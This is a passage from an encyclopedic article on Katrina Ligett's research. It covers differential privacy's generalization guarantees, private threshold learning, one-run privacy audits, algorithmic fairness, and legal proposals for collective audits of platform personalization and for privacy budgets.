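One remedy is to use a fresh part of the data for each question, but then the data needed grows at least in proportion to the number of questions. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed adding noise to the answers so that the whole exchange satisfies differential privacy. The data needed then grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. In the example, noise with a typical size of six percentage points on each of the first 1,000 answers would cut the vote's apparent accuracy to about 58%.

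Differential privacy helps because it limits how much any one record can influence the researcher's next question. If a stranger from the same population replaced one person in the sample, the researcher would be almost as likely as before to ask any given question. So, on average, the questions the researcher asks have nearly the same answers for people in the sample as for strangers.

That argument covers only the average case. The transfer theorem guarantees that if a method is differentially private and its answers are accurate for the sample, then with high probability they are also accurate for the population. Earlier proofs gave such loose bounds that splitting the data was better unless the dataset was enormous. Jung, Ligett and colleagues found a simpler proof with tighter bounds in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019).

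In their proof, they imagine that, once all the answers are fixed, the dataset is replaced with a new one drawn from all the datasets that could have led to the same answers, weighted by how likely each one is. The new dataset has exactly the same statistical relationship to the answers as the old one did, so the answers must be accurate for it too. A method can guarantee this only if its answers are close to the average over all the candidate datasets.

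That step does not depend on privacy. Privacy then keeps the average over the candidates close to the population value, because the answers reveal little about any one record. The difference is at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, or about three percentage points at $\varepsilon = 0.03$.

The full theorem also covers approximate differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that allows an extra probability $\delta$:

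$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

If every answer is within $\alpha$ of its sample value, except with probability $\beta$, then for any positive $c$ and $d$, every answer is within

$$\alpha + (e^{\varepsilon}-1) + c + 2d$$

of its population value, except with probability $\beta/c+\delta/d$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $c = d = 0.005$, the error is just under 10 percentage points, and the chance of failure is 200 times $\beta+\delta$. That multiplier is less costly than it looks. With noise from a bell curve, making $\beta$ and $\delta$ 200 times smaller requires only modestly more noise.

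For 10,000 questions, an error of at most 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula from Jung and colleagues gives a sample size of about 930,000 people. Splitting the data would take more than six million by a standard bound. For 100 questions, splitting still needs fewer people, about 41,000 compared with 80,000. The new proof improves the constants, but the required sample still grows with the square root of the number of questions, which earlier work had shown to be unavoidable in the worst case.

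Three months earlier, Ligett and Shenfeld (2019) had asked, in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, how far one could weaken differential privacy and still prevent this kind of error. Accurate answers alone do not prevent it. A method could accurately report that 41% of people smoke but encode the entire dataset in the later decimal places, and the researcher could use those digits to construct a very misleading next question.

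Ligett and Shenfeld measure how much an answer $r$ changes what an observer believes about a record picked at random from the sample. If $D(x)$ is the probability of record $x$ before the answer and $D(x\mid r)$ the probability after it, the stability loss is

$$\ell(r)=\sum_{x:\,D(x\mid r)>D(x)}\bigl(D(x\mid r)-D(x)\bigr).$$

For example, suppose a population contains four equally common blood types. After seeing an answer, an observer thinks a random record in the sample has a 40% chance of being type A and a 20% chance of being each of the others. Only type A has become more likely, rising from 25% to 40%, so the loss is 0.15.

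A method has local statistical stability if large losses are rare. Formally, for any set $R$ of possible answers with average loss $\ell(R)$, the product $\Pr[R]\cdot(\ell(R)-\varepsilon)$ must be at most $\delta$. Later processing of the answers cannot increase the loss, and the total loss over successive questions is at most the sum of the individual losses.

In the blood-type example, the researcher could next ask what share of the sample is type A. The expected answer is 40%, but the population value is 25%, so a method that is accurate for the sample will tend to be wrong about the population. This is why stability is necessary, and Ligett and Shenfeld also proved that it is sufficient. A method that is stable and accurate for the sample is accurate for the population, even when each question depends on earlier answers. The two results match except that the proof of necessity uses one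 extra question. Both apply to questions about averages, such as counting queries.

Every differentially private method is stable in this sense, and so are several other kinds of method. The condition has been more useful for understanding the problem than for solving it. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) notes that the condition had "not yielded new algorithmic insights". Shenfeld and Ligett continued the work in a 2023 paper, *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*.

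### Learning thresholds privately

Suppose everyone who takes more than some unknown dose of a drug has a reaction. A hospital knows each patient's dose and who reacted. The task is to find a cutoff that predicts reactions in new patients.

Without privacy, the number of patients needed depends on the desired accuracy but not on how finely the hospital measures doses. With privacy, it also depends on $|X|$, the number of possible doses. The cutoff has to fall near the boundary between the two groups, but it cannot depend much on the few patients closest to that boundary. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proves that the task is impossible with infinitely many possible doses, even under approximate differential privacy.

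Under the original definition of differential privacy, a general method needs a number of patients that grows with $\log|X|$. Approximate differential privacy allows far slower growth, which researchers measure with the iterated logarithm, $\log^*|X|$, the number of times one must take a base-2 logarithm before the result is at most 1. For $2^{64}$ possible doses, the results are 64, 6, about 2.6, about 1.4 and about 0.5, so $\log^*|X|$ is 5.

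In 2013, Amos Beimel, Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer gave a method that needs about $2^{O(\log^*|X|)}$ people. The best lower bound was proportional to $\log^*|X|$, which left an exponential gap. In *Privately Learning Thresholds* (2019), Haim Kaplan, Ligett, Yishay Mansour, Moni Naor and Stemmer nearly closed it, with a method that needs

$$\tilde{O}\bigl((\log^*|X|)^{1.5}\bigr)$$

people. *~Optimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2022) later reduced the exponent from 1.5 to 1, which matches the lower bound up to smaller factors.

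For $2^{64}$ possible doses, the three rates are roughly $2^5 = 32$, $5^{1.5} \approx 11$ and 5. The notation hides constants and smaller factors, so these are not numbers of patients. Since $\log^*|X|$ is still only 5 for $2^{65{,}536}$ possible doses, the hidden factors probably matter more to a hospital than the exponent. The papers mainly establish how the amount of data needed for privacy grows with the number of possible values.

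The 2013 method works for a broad family of problems called quasi-concave optimization, in which raising the cutoff first improves a score and then worsens it, with no second peak. Researchers also use the method to learn halfspaces, the equivalent of thresholds in several dimensions. *Private Learning of Halfspaces* (2020) raises the question of whether the result of Kaplan, Ligett and their co-authors extends to the whole family. A later proof, cited in *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2025), showed that it does not, because the exponential dependence on $\log^*|X|$ is unavoidable for the family in general. The 2025 paper explores ways to avoid this dependence in geometric problems such as halfspaces.

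### Privacy audits in one training run

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, but the limit may be loose, and mistakes in the proof or the software can make it wrong. A privacy audit attacks the algorithm to find a lower limit. A classic audit runs the algorithm hundreds or thousands of times on two datasets that differ in one record and looks for differences in the results. This often takes too much computation when each run trains a machine learning model.

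In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski proved that an audit can give a valid lower limit on $\varepsilon$ from a single training run. The auditor prepares many test records and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, an attacker looks at the output and guesses the coin flips, skipping any they are too unsure of. If the algorithm satisfies differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. Getting 80 of 100 guesses right suggests an $\varepsilon$ of $\ln(80/20)$, or about 1.39. Allowing for luck, the auditor can be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.96.

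Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, studied how close this lower limit can get to the true value, even with the best possible attacker. They describe three algorithms that have no differential privacy at any finite $\varepsilon$, yet look almost perfectly private in a one-run audit:

- One publishes a single record chosen at random. That person loses all privacy, but the attacker learns nothing about the many other records.
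- Another publishes the entire dataset with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise publishes nothing. The best attacker is right only 50.5% of the time on average, because a single run will probably reveal nothing.
- The last publishes only whether the number of included records is odd or even. Somebody who knew about all the records but one could work out the remaining one, and differential privacy has to protect against such a person. The attacker in the audit does not know the other coin flips and can do no better than chance.

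Keinan and colleagues call the last problem interference. They proved that these three problems account for the entire gap between the best one-run audit and the true $\varepsilon$. The audit can approach the true value only if the number of records with nearly the worst possible privacy loss grows without limit. Here, privacy loss means what an attacker can learn about a record without knowing the others. Algorithms that process every record separately meet this condition, but an algorithm that publishes a single count does not. The attacker's accuracy against it falls toward 50% as the dataset grows.

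Interference also affects DP-SGD, the main algorithm for training machine learning models with differential privacy. At each step, DP-SGD limits the size of every example's contribution, sums the contributions and adds noise. Auditors can keep test records from interfering with each other by giving each one its own coordinate, one of the numbers that training adjusts.

Keinan and colleagues found that it can be better to let records share a coordinate. Adding records increases the interference between them, but it also gives the attacker more chances to find one it can guess with confidence. In simulations with 1,000 coordinates and enough noise to guarantee $\varepsilon = 2$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the average lower limit on $\varepsilon$ was 0.49 with one record per coordinate and 0.62 with eight, both far below 2.

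They also proposed an adaptive audit, in which the attacker learns the correct answer after each guess. Suppose three records share a coordinate and the total shows that two of them were included. An attacker who learns that the first was included and the second was not can infer that the third was included. Keinan and colleagues proved that the lower limits remain valid despite this help. In a simplified version of DP-SGD with a single training step, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five records per coordinate, while the adaptive one kept improving. They have not yet tested the adaptive audit on realistic training runs.

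*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), which appeared at about the same time, also examines when one-run audits are feasible, and Keinan and colleagues adapted the term "interference" from it. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with tight audits of various common algorithms using a more detailed description of privacy than a single $\varepsilon$. This approach still fails on the odd-or-even example, where the output contains no information about any one record for an attacker who does not know the others.

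A high result from a one-run audit is therefore strong evidence of a privacy problem, but a low one does little to show that an algorithm is safe. Keinan and colleagues, who revised their paper in February 2026, hope that understanding the gaps will stop companies from using audits as a "fig leaf for algorithms with poor privacy guarantees".

### Algorithmic fairness

In Jerusalem, Ligett began working on fairness with Bechavod in the 2017 paper *Learning Fair Classifiers*. In 2019 they worked with Aaron Roth, Bo Waggoner and Steven Wu on fair decisions with partial feedback, as when a bank finds out whether applicants would repay a loan only if it lends to them. A 2021 paper with Wu and Juba Ziani considers people who change their behavior to get a better score, and how a learning algorithm can use those changes to discover which features actually affect the outcome.

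In 2025, Benger and Ligett presented *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* at FORC. The best-known tradeoff in the field arises when the outcome an algorithm predicts is more common in one group than in another. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. In each group, the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay, and 80% of the loans it makes are repaid. It must then approve 20% of the people in group A who would not repay, but only 5% of those in group B.

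The groups fare equally by those two measures. But in group A the lender approves 40 people who repay and 10 who default, so 20% of the group's 50 would-be defaulters get a loan. In group B it approves 16 who repay and 4 who default, which is 5% of the 80 would-be defaulters. When the groups' repayment rates differ, no rule that approves both some repayers and some defaulters can equalize all three percentages.

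## Data governance and AI policy

An outsider needs records on many applicants from both groups to check a lender for any of these disparities. Checking who sees a job ad on social media takes similar records, which usually only the platform has. Since at least 2019, Ligett has worked with legal scholars on how outsiders could get this broad view of the data without exposing the people in it.

The main product of this work is a law review article, Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett's *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective to Address the Harms of Platform Personalization* (2023). Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero was then a research fellow at the Hebrew University, and Alexandra Wood was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The three had presented a shorter version at the 2022 ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law. They argue that platforms' harms, and the data behind them, involve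 whole groups of people, so giving each user more control over their own data cannot prevent the harms.

### Two flows of data

Hebrew University's *The Collective Aspect of ‘Incoming Vector’ Personalization* credits Ligett with the term "outgoing vector" for the flow of data from users to platforms. This data includes likes, messages and visits to other websites, and sometimes a phone's location or purchases in shops. Platforms send back posts, ads and suggested groups along the "incoming vector", personalizing both the content and the order in which it appears. People's reactions give the platform more data, which it uses to choose what to show them next.

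Efforts to protect privacy have mostly dealt with the information that flows from users. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues are more concerned with the information that flows to them, which they link to discrimination, manipulation, misinformation and social polarization. They acknowledge that the evidence on some of these harms is unsettled. For instance, nobody yet knows whether personalization reduces or increases polarization.

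*We Need to Focus on How Our Data Is Used* (Ligett and Nissim, 2023), a three-page article in *Communications of the ACM*, brought the distinction to computer scientists. A rule about sharing could stop a pharmacy from selling its customer records to a platform, but it would take a rule about use to stop the platform from guessing, from what a user reads, that she is pregnant, and then leaving her out of the audience for a job ad.

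### Why consent is not enough

Platforms can learn about people from other people's data. If Bob has never joined a social network but many of his friends have uploaded their contact lists, the network can work out much of his social circle. It can also use data from strangers. For example, it can find patterns in the likes, photos and language of users who state their gender, then use them to guess the gender of users who don't. A small minority of willing users is enough, for the same reason that a survey of a few thousand people can describe a whole country.

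The argument that no individual can withhold their data is a little too strong, because refusing to share still protects details that nobody could predict, such as what someone wrote to a friend last night. But patterns in other people's data might reveal that someone probably has diabetes. Refusing also does much less to protect traits such as gender, income or political views, which are often what a platform needs to personalize content.

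Many of the harms also make sense only when one compares people. If Jane were the only user of a service, it could not discriminate against her, because nobody else would be getting better treatment. A Black user who never sees a particular housing ad cannot tell whether the platform is discriminating, since most white users may not have seen it either.

Consent also has more familiar problems, since users can't negotiate the terms of service and few read them. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading every privacy policy would cost $781 billion a year in lost productivity. But better-written policies would not solve the problem that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues describe, because one user's choice doesn't control what the platform does with other people's data.

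They find the same weakness in several bills before the US Congress. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act would let users switch to a feed that does not rely on personal data, such as one in reverse chronological order. If that feed still included friends' shared posts, it would contain whatever the algorithm had promoted to those friends. The DETOUR Act would require consent for psychological experiments on users. If Alice refused but her friend Bob agreed, Alice could still see content because Bob had interacted with it during an experiment.

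### The collective perspective

The article's alternative is a "collective perspective", in which an independent body would continuously measure how people's characteristics and behavior relate to the content they receive, across a large and representative population. Earlier transparency efforts each provide only part of this.

| Effort | What outsiders can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Ads Act (US bill) | Who paid for a political ad and whom it targeted | Who actually saw it, and any content other than ads |
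| Ad database in the draft EU Digital Services Act | The ad, its targeting criteria and the number of viewers | The viewers' personal characteristics |
| Academic experiments | Both flows of data | Anything beyond one issue at one time |
| Mozilla Rally, a research project using volunteers' browsers | Both flows of data, over time | A formal privacy guarantee |

Targeting criteria alone can be misleading because the platform's algorithm also affects who sees an ad. An employer might target all adults and still reach mostly men. The auditor would sometimes also need to know where the platform got a piece of information, because a law could, for example, allow personalization based on what users say about themselves but forbid it for traits the platform has inferred.

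The number of people an audit needs depends on the size of the disparity. Suppose a platform shows a housing ad to 10% of its white users and 5% of its Black users. An audit would need about 430 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 10% and 9%, it would need about 13,500 from each. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues estimate that useful audits could require from dozens to hundreds of thousands of people. Testing for many kinds of harm at once also takes more people, since some disparities will appear by chance.

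They suggest protecting participants with local differential privacy, which adds noise before the data leaves a person's device. In a simple version, software on each phone gives the true answer to "did this ad appear?" with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. This satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. One person's "yes" is weak evidence that they saw the ad. But if the true rates in the two groups are 10% and 5%, about 30% and 27.5% will report having seen the ad, and the auditor can work backward to the real rates.

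With this noise, the auditor needs a much larger sample. Detecting the gap between 10% and 5% takes about 5,100 people from each group instead of 430, and detecting the gap between 10% and 9% takes about 131,000 instead of 13,500. These figures apply if the auditor knows each participant's race. Adding noise to the answer about race as well would raise them further.

Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that they also recommend, can reduce the amount of noise needed. Suppose "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. A phone whose answer is 1 could split it into 412, −937 and 526, which add up to 1, and send each number to a different organization. Each organization adds up the numbers it receives and publishes only the total. The three totals add up to the number of people who saw the ad, but no organization learns any individual's answer. Differential privacy then requires only a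 small amount of noise in the final result.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would not leave the audits to platforms. Platforms already have all the data, but their financial interests conflict with those of their users. The auditor could instead be a government agency, a closely regulated company or nonprofit, or a cooperative of users. Legislation would give the auditor access to the data, restrict what it could share and require it to use privacy tools like those above. Approved researchers, journalists or regulators could then ask it questions.

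Getting access to platform data is an obstacle for outside researchers. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of three New York University researchers who were studying political ads, saying that their automated data collection put users' privacy at risk. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a law could let users install software that shows an outside auditor what they see on a platform, even if the platform's terms of service forbid it.

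This might not produce a representative sample, however, because people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Ligett and Roth's earlier work on paying for private data dealt with a similar bias. Getting the data from platforms would avoid the volunteer bias, but then the auditor would depend on the companies it was checking.

An audit could also find a disparity without explaining it. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that women saw fewer ads for science and engineering careers, even though the ads were meant to be gender-neutral. Advertisers pay more to reach women, so an algorithm that keeps costs down can show the ads mostly to men. The collective perspective would reveal the disparity, but deciding whether it is illegal and who should fix it would take further investigation.

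The most serious objection in the literature is to differential privacy in general. In *Between Privacy and Utility*, Seeman and Susser warn that it could shield companies that collect data from liability and criticism without substantively protecting people from privacy harms. This is especially worrying for personalization, because differential privacy is designed to let algorithms learn patterns about groups. A platform could satisfy it with a small $\varepsilon$, learn which reading habits suggest pregnancy, and apply the pattern to a woman who has told it nothing.

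Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues do not discuss this objection directly, but their proposal avoids much of it. They use differential privacy to protect people who contribute to an audit, not as evidence that a platform's content is harmless. They also want lawmakers to require platforms to cooperate, which would make it harder for companies to refuse on privacy grounds.

### Decentralized AI

Another way to limit platforms' power is to keep data from them. Projects such as Solid let people store their data in a place they control and choose which apps can use it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues see a role for such tools, but argue that the tools cannot prevent harms from the incoming flow because they treat data as an individual matter.

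Ligett and the legal scholar Tomer Shadmy considered decentralization more broadly in *Reimagining Decentralized AI* (2024). They compared the current technology with researchers' early hopes for decentralized machine learning, which included privacy and more agency for users, as well as competition and collaboration among companies and civic groups.

Federated learning, one of the paper's topics, illustrates the difference between these goals. When a company uses it to improve a phone keyboard, for example, each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's typing and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. The messages stay on the phones, although the changes can leak information about them unless the designers add further protection. But even when the data is decentralized, the company that runs the server typically still chooses what the model learns to do and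 who may use it. Ligett and Shadmy conclude that decentralized systems need both legal and technical changes to reach their "liberating potential".

### Privacy as a limited resource

Economists usually describe data as nonrival, meaning that any number of companies can use the same data at once. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti ask who should own data about consumers. In their model, companies that own the data share too little of it because competitors could use it against them. If consumers own it and can easily sell it to many companies, the outcome is close to the best possible. Banning data sales to protect privacy can lead to a worse outcome than either form of ownership.

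In *On the Rival Nature of Data* (2025), Gordon-Tapiero, Ligett and Nissim challenge the usual view that data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. Muhammad Saad of Georgetown University joined them for a 2026 follow-up, *On the Rival Nature of Data Use in the Context of Privacy*, which distinguishes data from its use. Copying a file does not use it up, but every answer computed from a sensitive file reveals something about the people in it, and these privacy losses accumulate.

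For example, suppose a university reports that the 20 people in a department earn $80,000 on average. A separate study reports that the 19 people other than the department head earn $78,000 on average. Neither figure reveals anybody's salary, but together they show that the head earns $118,000.

Data holders can use differential privacy to track such losses. They can set a total $\varepsilon$, often called a privacy budget, and divide it among users. Suppose ten research teams each want to ask one counting query about 1,000 patients, and the total budget is $\varepsilon = 1$. If they share it equally, the noise in each answer has a typical size of one percentage point. If the first team uses 90% of the budget and the other nine share the rest equally, the typical noise in each of their answers rises to nine percentage points. One team's use of the data therefore leaves less of the budget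 for the others, even though the file is unchanged.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues conclude that different users of the same sensitive data should coordinate and share one privacy budget. They say regulators should also limit the number or accuracy of the answers and give priority to uses that reduce privacy less. In a February 2026 presentation, *Navigating the Data Use & Privacy Tradeoff*, they proposed appointing "data curators" to allocate the budgets and enforce them. They say that American regulation recognizes that harmless releases can become harmful in combination, but still governs each dataset separately when it is released.

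They also recommend synthetic data, which Ligett's 2008 method and MWEM produce. Creating it uses part of the privacy budget, but analysts can then study it without using any more. It is reliable only for the chosen types of questions, so somebody still has to decide which questions matter most.

A privacy budget cannot settle that decision, and it doesn't measure whether a use of data is good for society. *Thinking of data as an economic good* (2022) argues that economic approaches to data governance in general lead to more data production and distract from other digital problems. The first criticism does not apply to the proposal from Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues, who want less data use. The second is stronger, because a company could stay within its privacy budget and still use what it learns to discriminate.

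The limit also applies to the audits that Ligett and her co-authors proposed in 2023. Each measurement uses up some of the participants' privacy, so an auditor that monitors platforms continuously would need to keep finding new participants, accept noisier results or ask fewer questions.

The nonrival view remains influential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Jones and Tonetti's model to assess India's data protection law, which gives people control of their data through consent. It concludes that this control would be the best arrangement in the model if consent worked as a license people could grant easily and widely, but that their actual behavior prevents this.

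### The European grant and data cooperatives

In November 2023, the European Research Council announced a Consolidator Grant, its award for mid-career scientists, to fund Ligett's work on collective audits of algorithmic personalization. These audits would combine many users' experiences to examine how a system affects them. They differ from the privacy audits she has studied with Keinan and Shenfeld, which test how much an algorithm reveals about its data.

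CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists three objectives:

1. Develop mathematical concepts and definitions for describing problems with personalization and deciding which matter most.
2. Solve the main algorithmic problems in auditing these systems while protecting participants' privacy.
3. Build an understanding of the legal and ethical context into the work.

The first matters because an auditor has to know what to measure. If men and women see different job ads, the cause could be their stated interests, their past clicks, the prices advertisers pay or a guess about their gender. Some of these causes may be acceptable and others not. Research on data privacy had a similar problem until 2006, when differential privacy gave researchers a precise definition of it, which let them prove what an algorithm could and could not guarantee.

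Ligett has also worked with Nissim and others at Georgetown on data cooperatives, organizations whose members pool their data and decide together how others may use it. A working group on the subject met at the Simons Institute in spring 2019, and workshops at Georgetown and the Hebrew University followed. The Georgetown Data Co-ops Lab lists a 2020 talk by Ligett, Nissim and Anouk Ruhaak on the progress and challenges of real cooperatives.

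Data cooperatives could carry out the audits that the 2023 article proposes, and the EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, expressly covers their services. Their bargaining power is less certain. If a platform can learn what it needs from a small minority of users, a cooperative that withholds its members' data may not deprive the platform of much. Cooperatives that are large or whose members have unusual data would have more bargaining power.

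### Posts in law and policy

From July 2022 to February 2023, Ligett was a Microsoft visiting professor at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which brings together researchers in computer science and public policy. She was general chair of the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law in Munich in March 2025. The papers on decentralized AI and on rival data appeared at the symposium in 2024 and 2025.

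Ligett also served on the steering committee of the AI Index, an annual Stanford report that collects data on AI research, investment, policy and other trends. She co-authored the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes the report, announced six new members on January 20, 2026, and thanked departing members Ligett and John Etchemendy.
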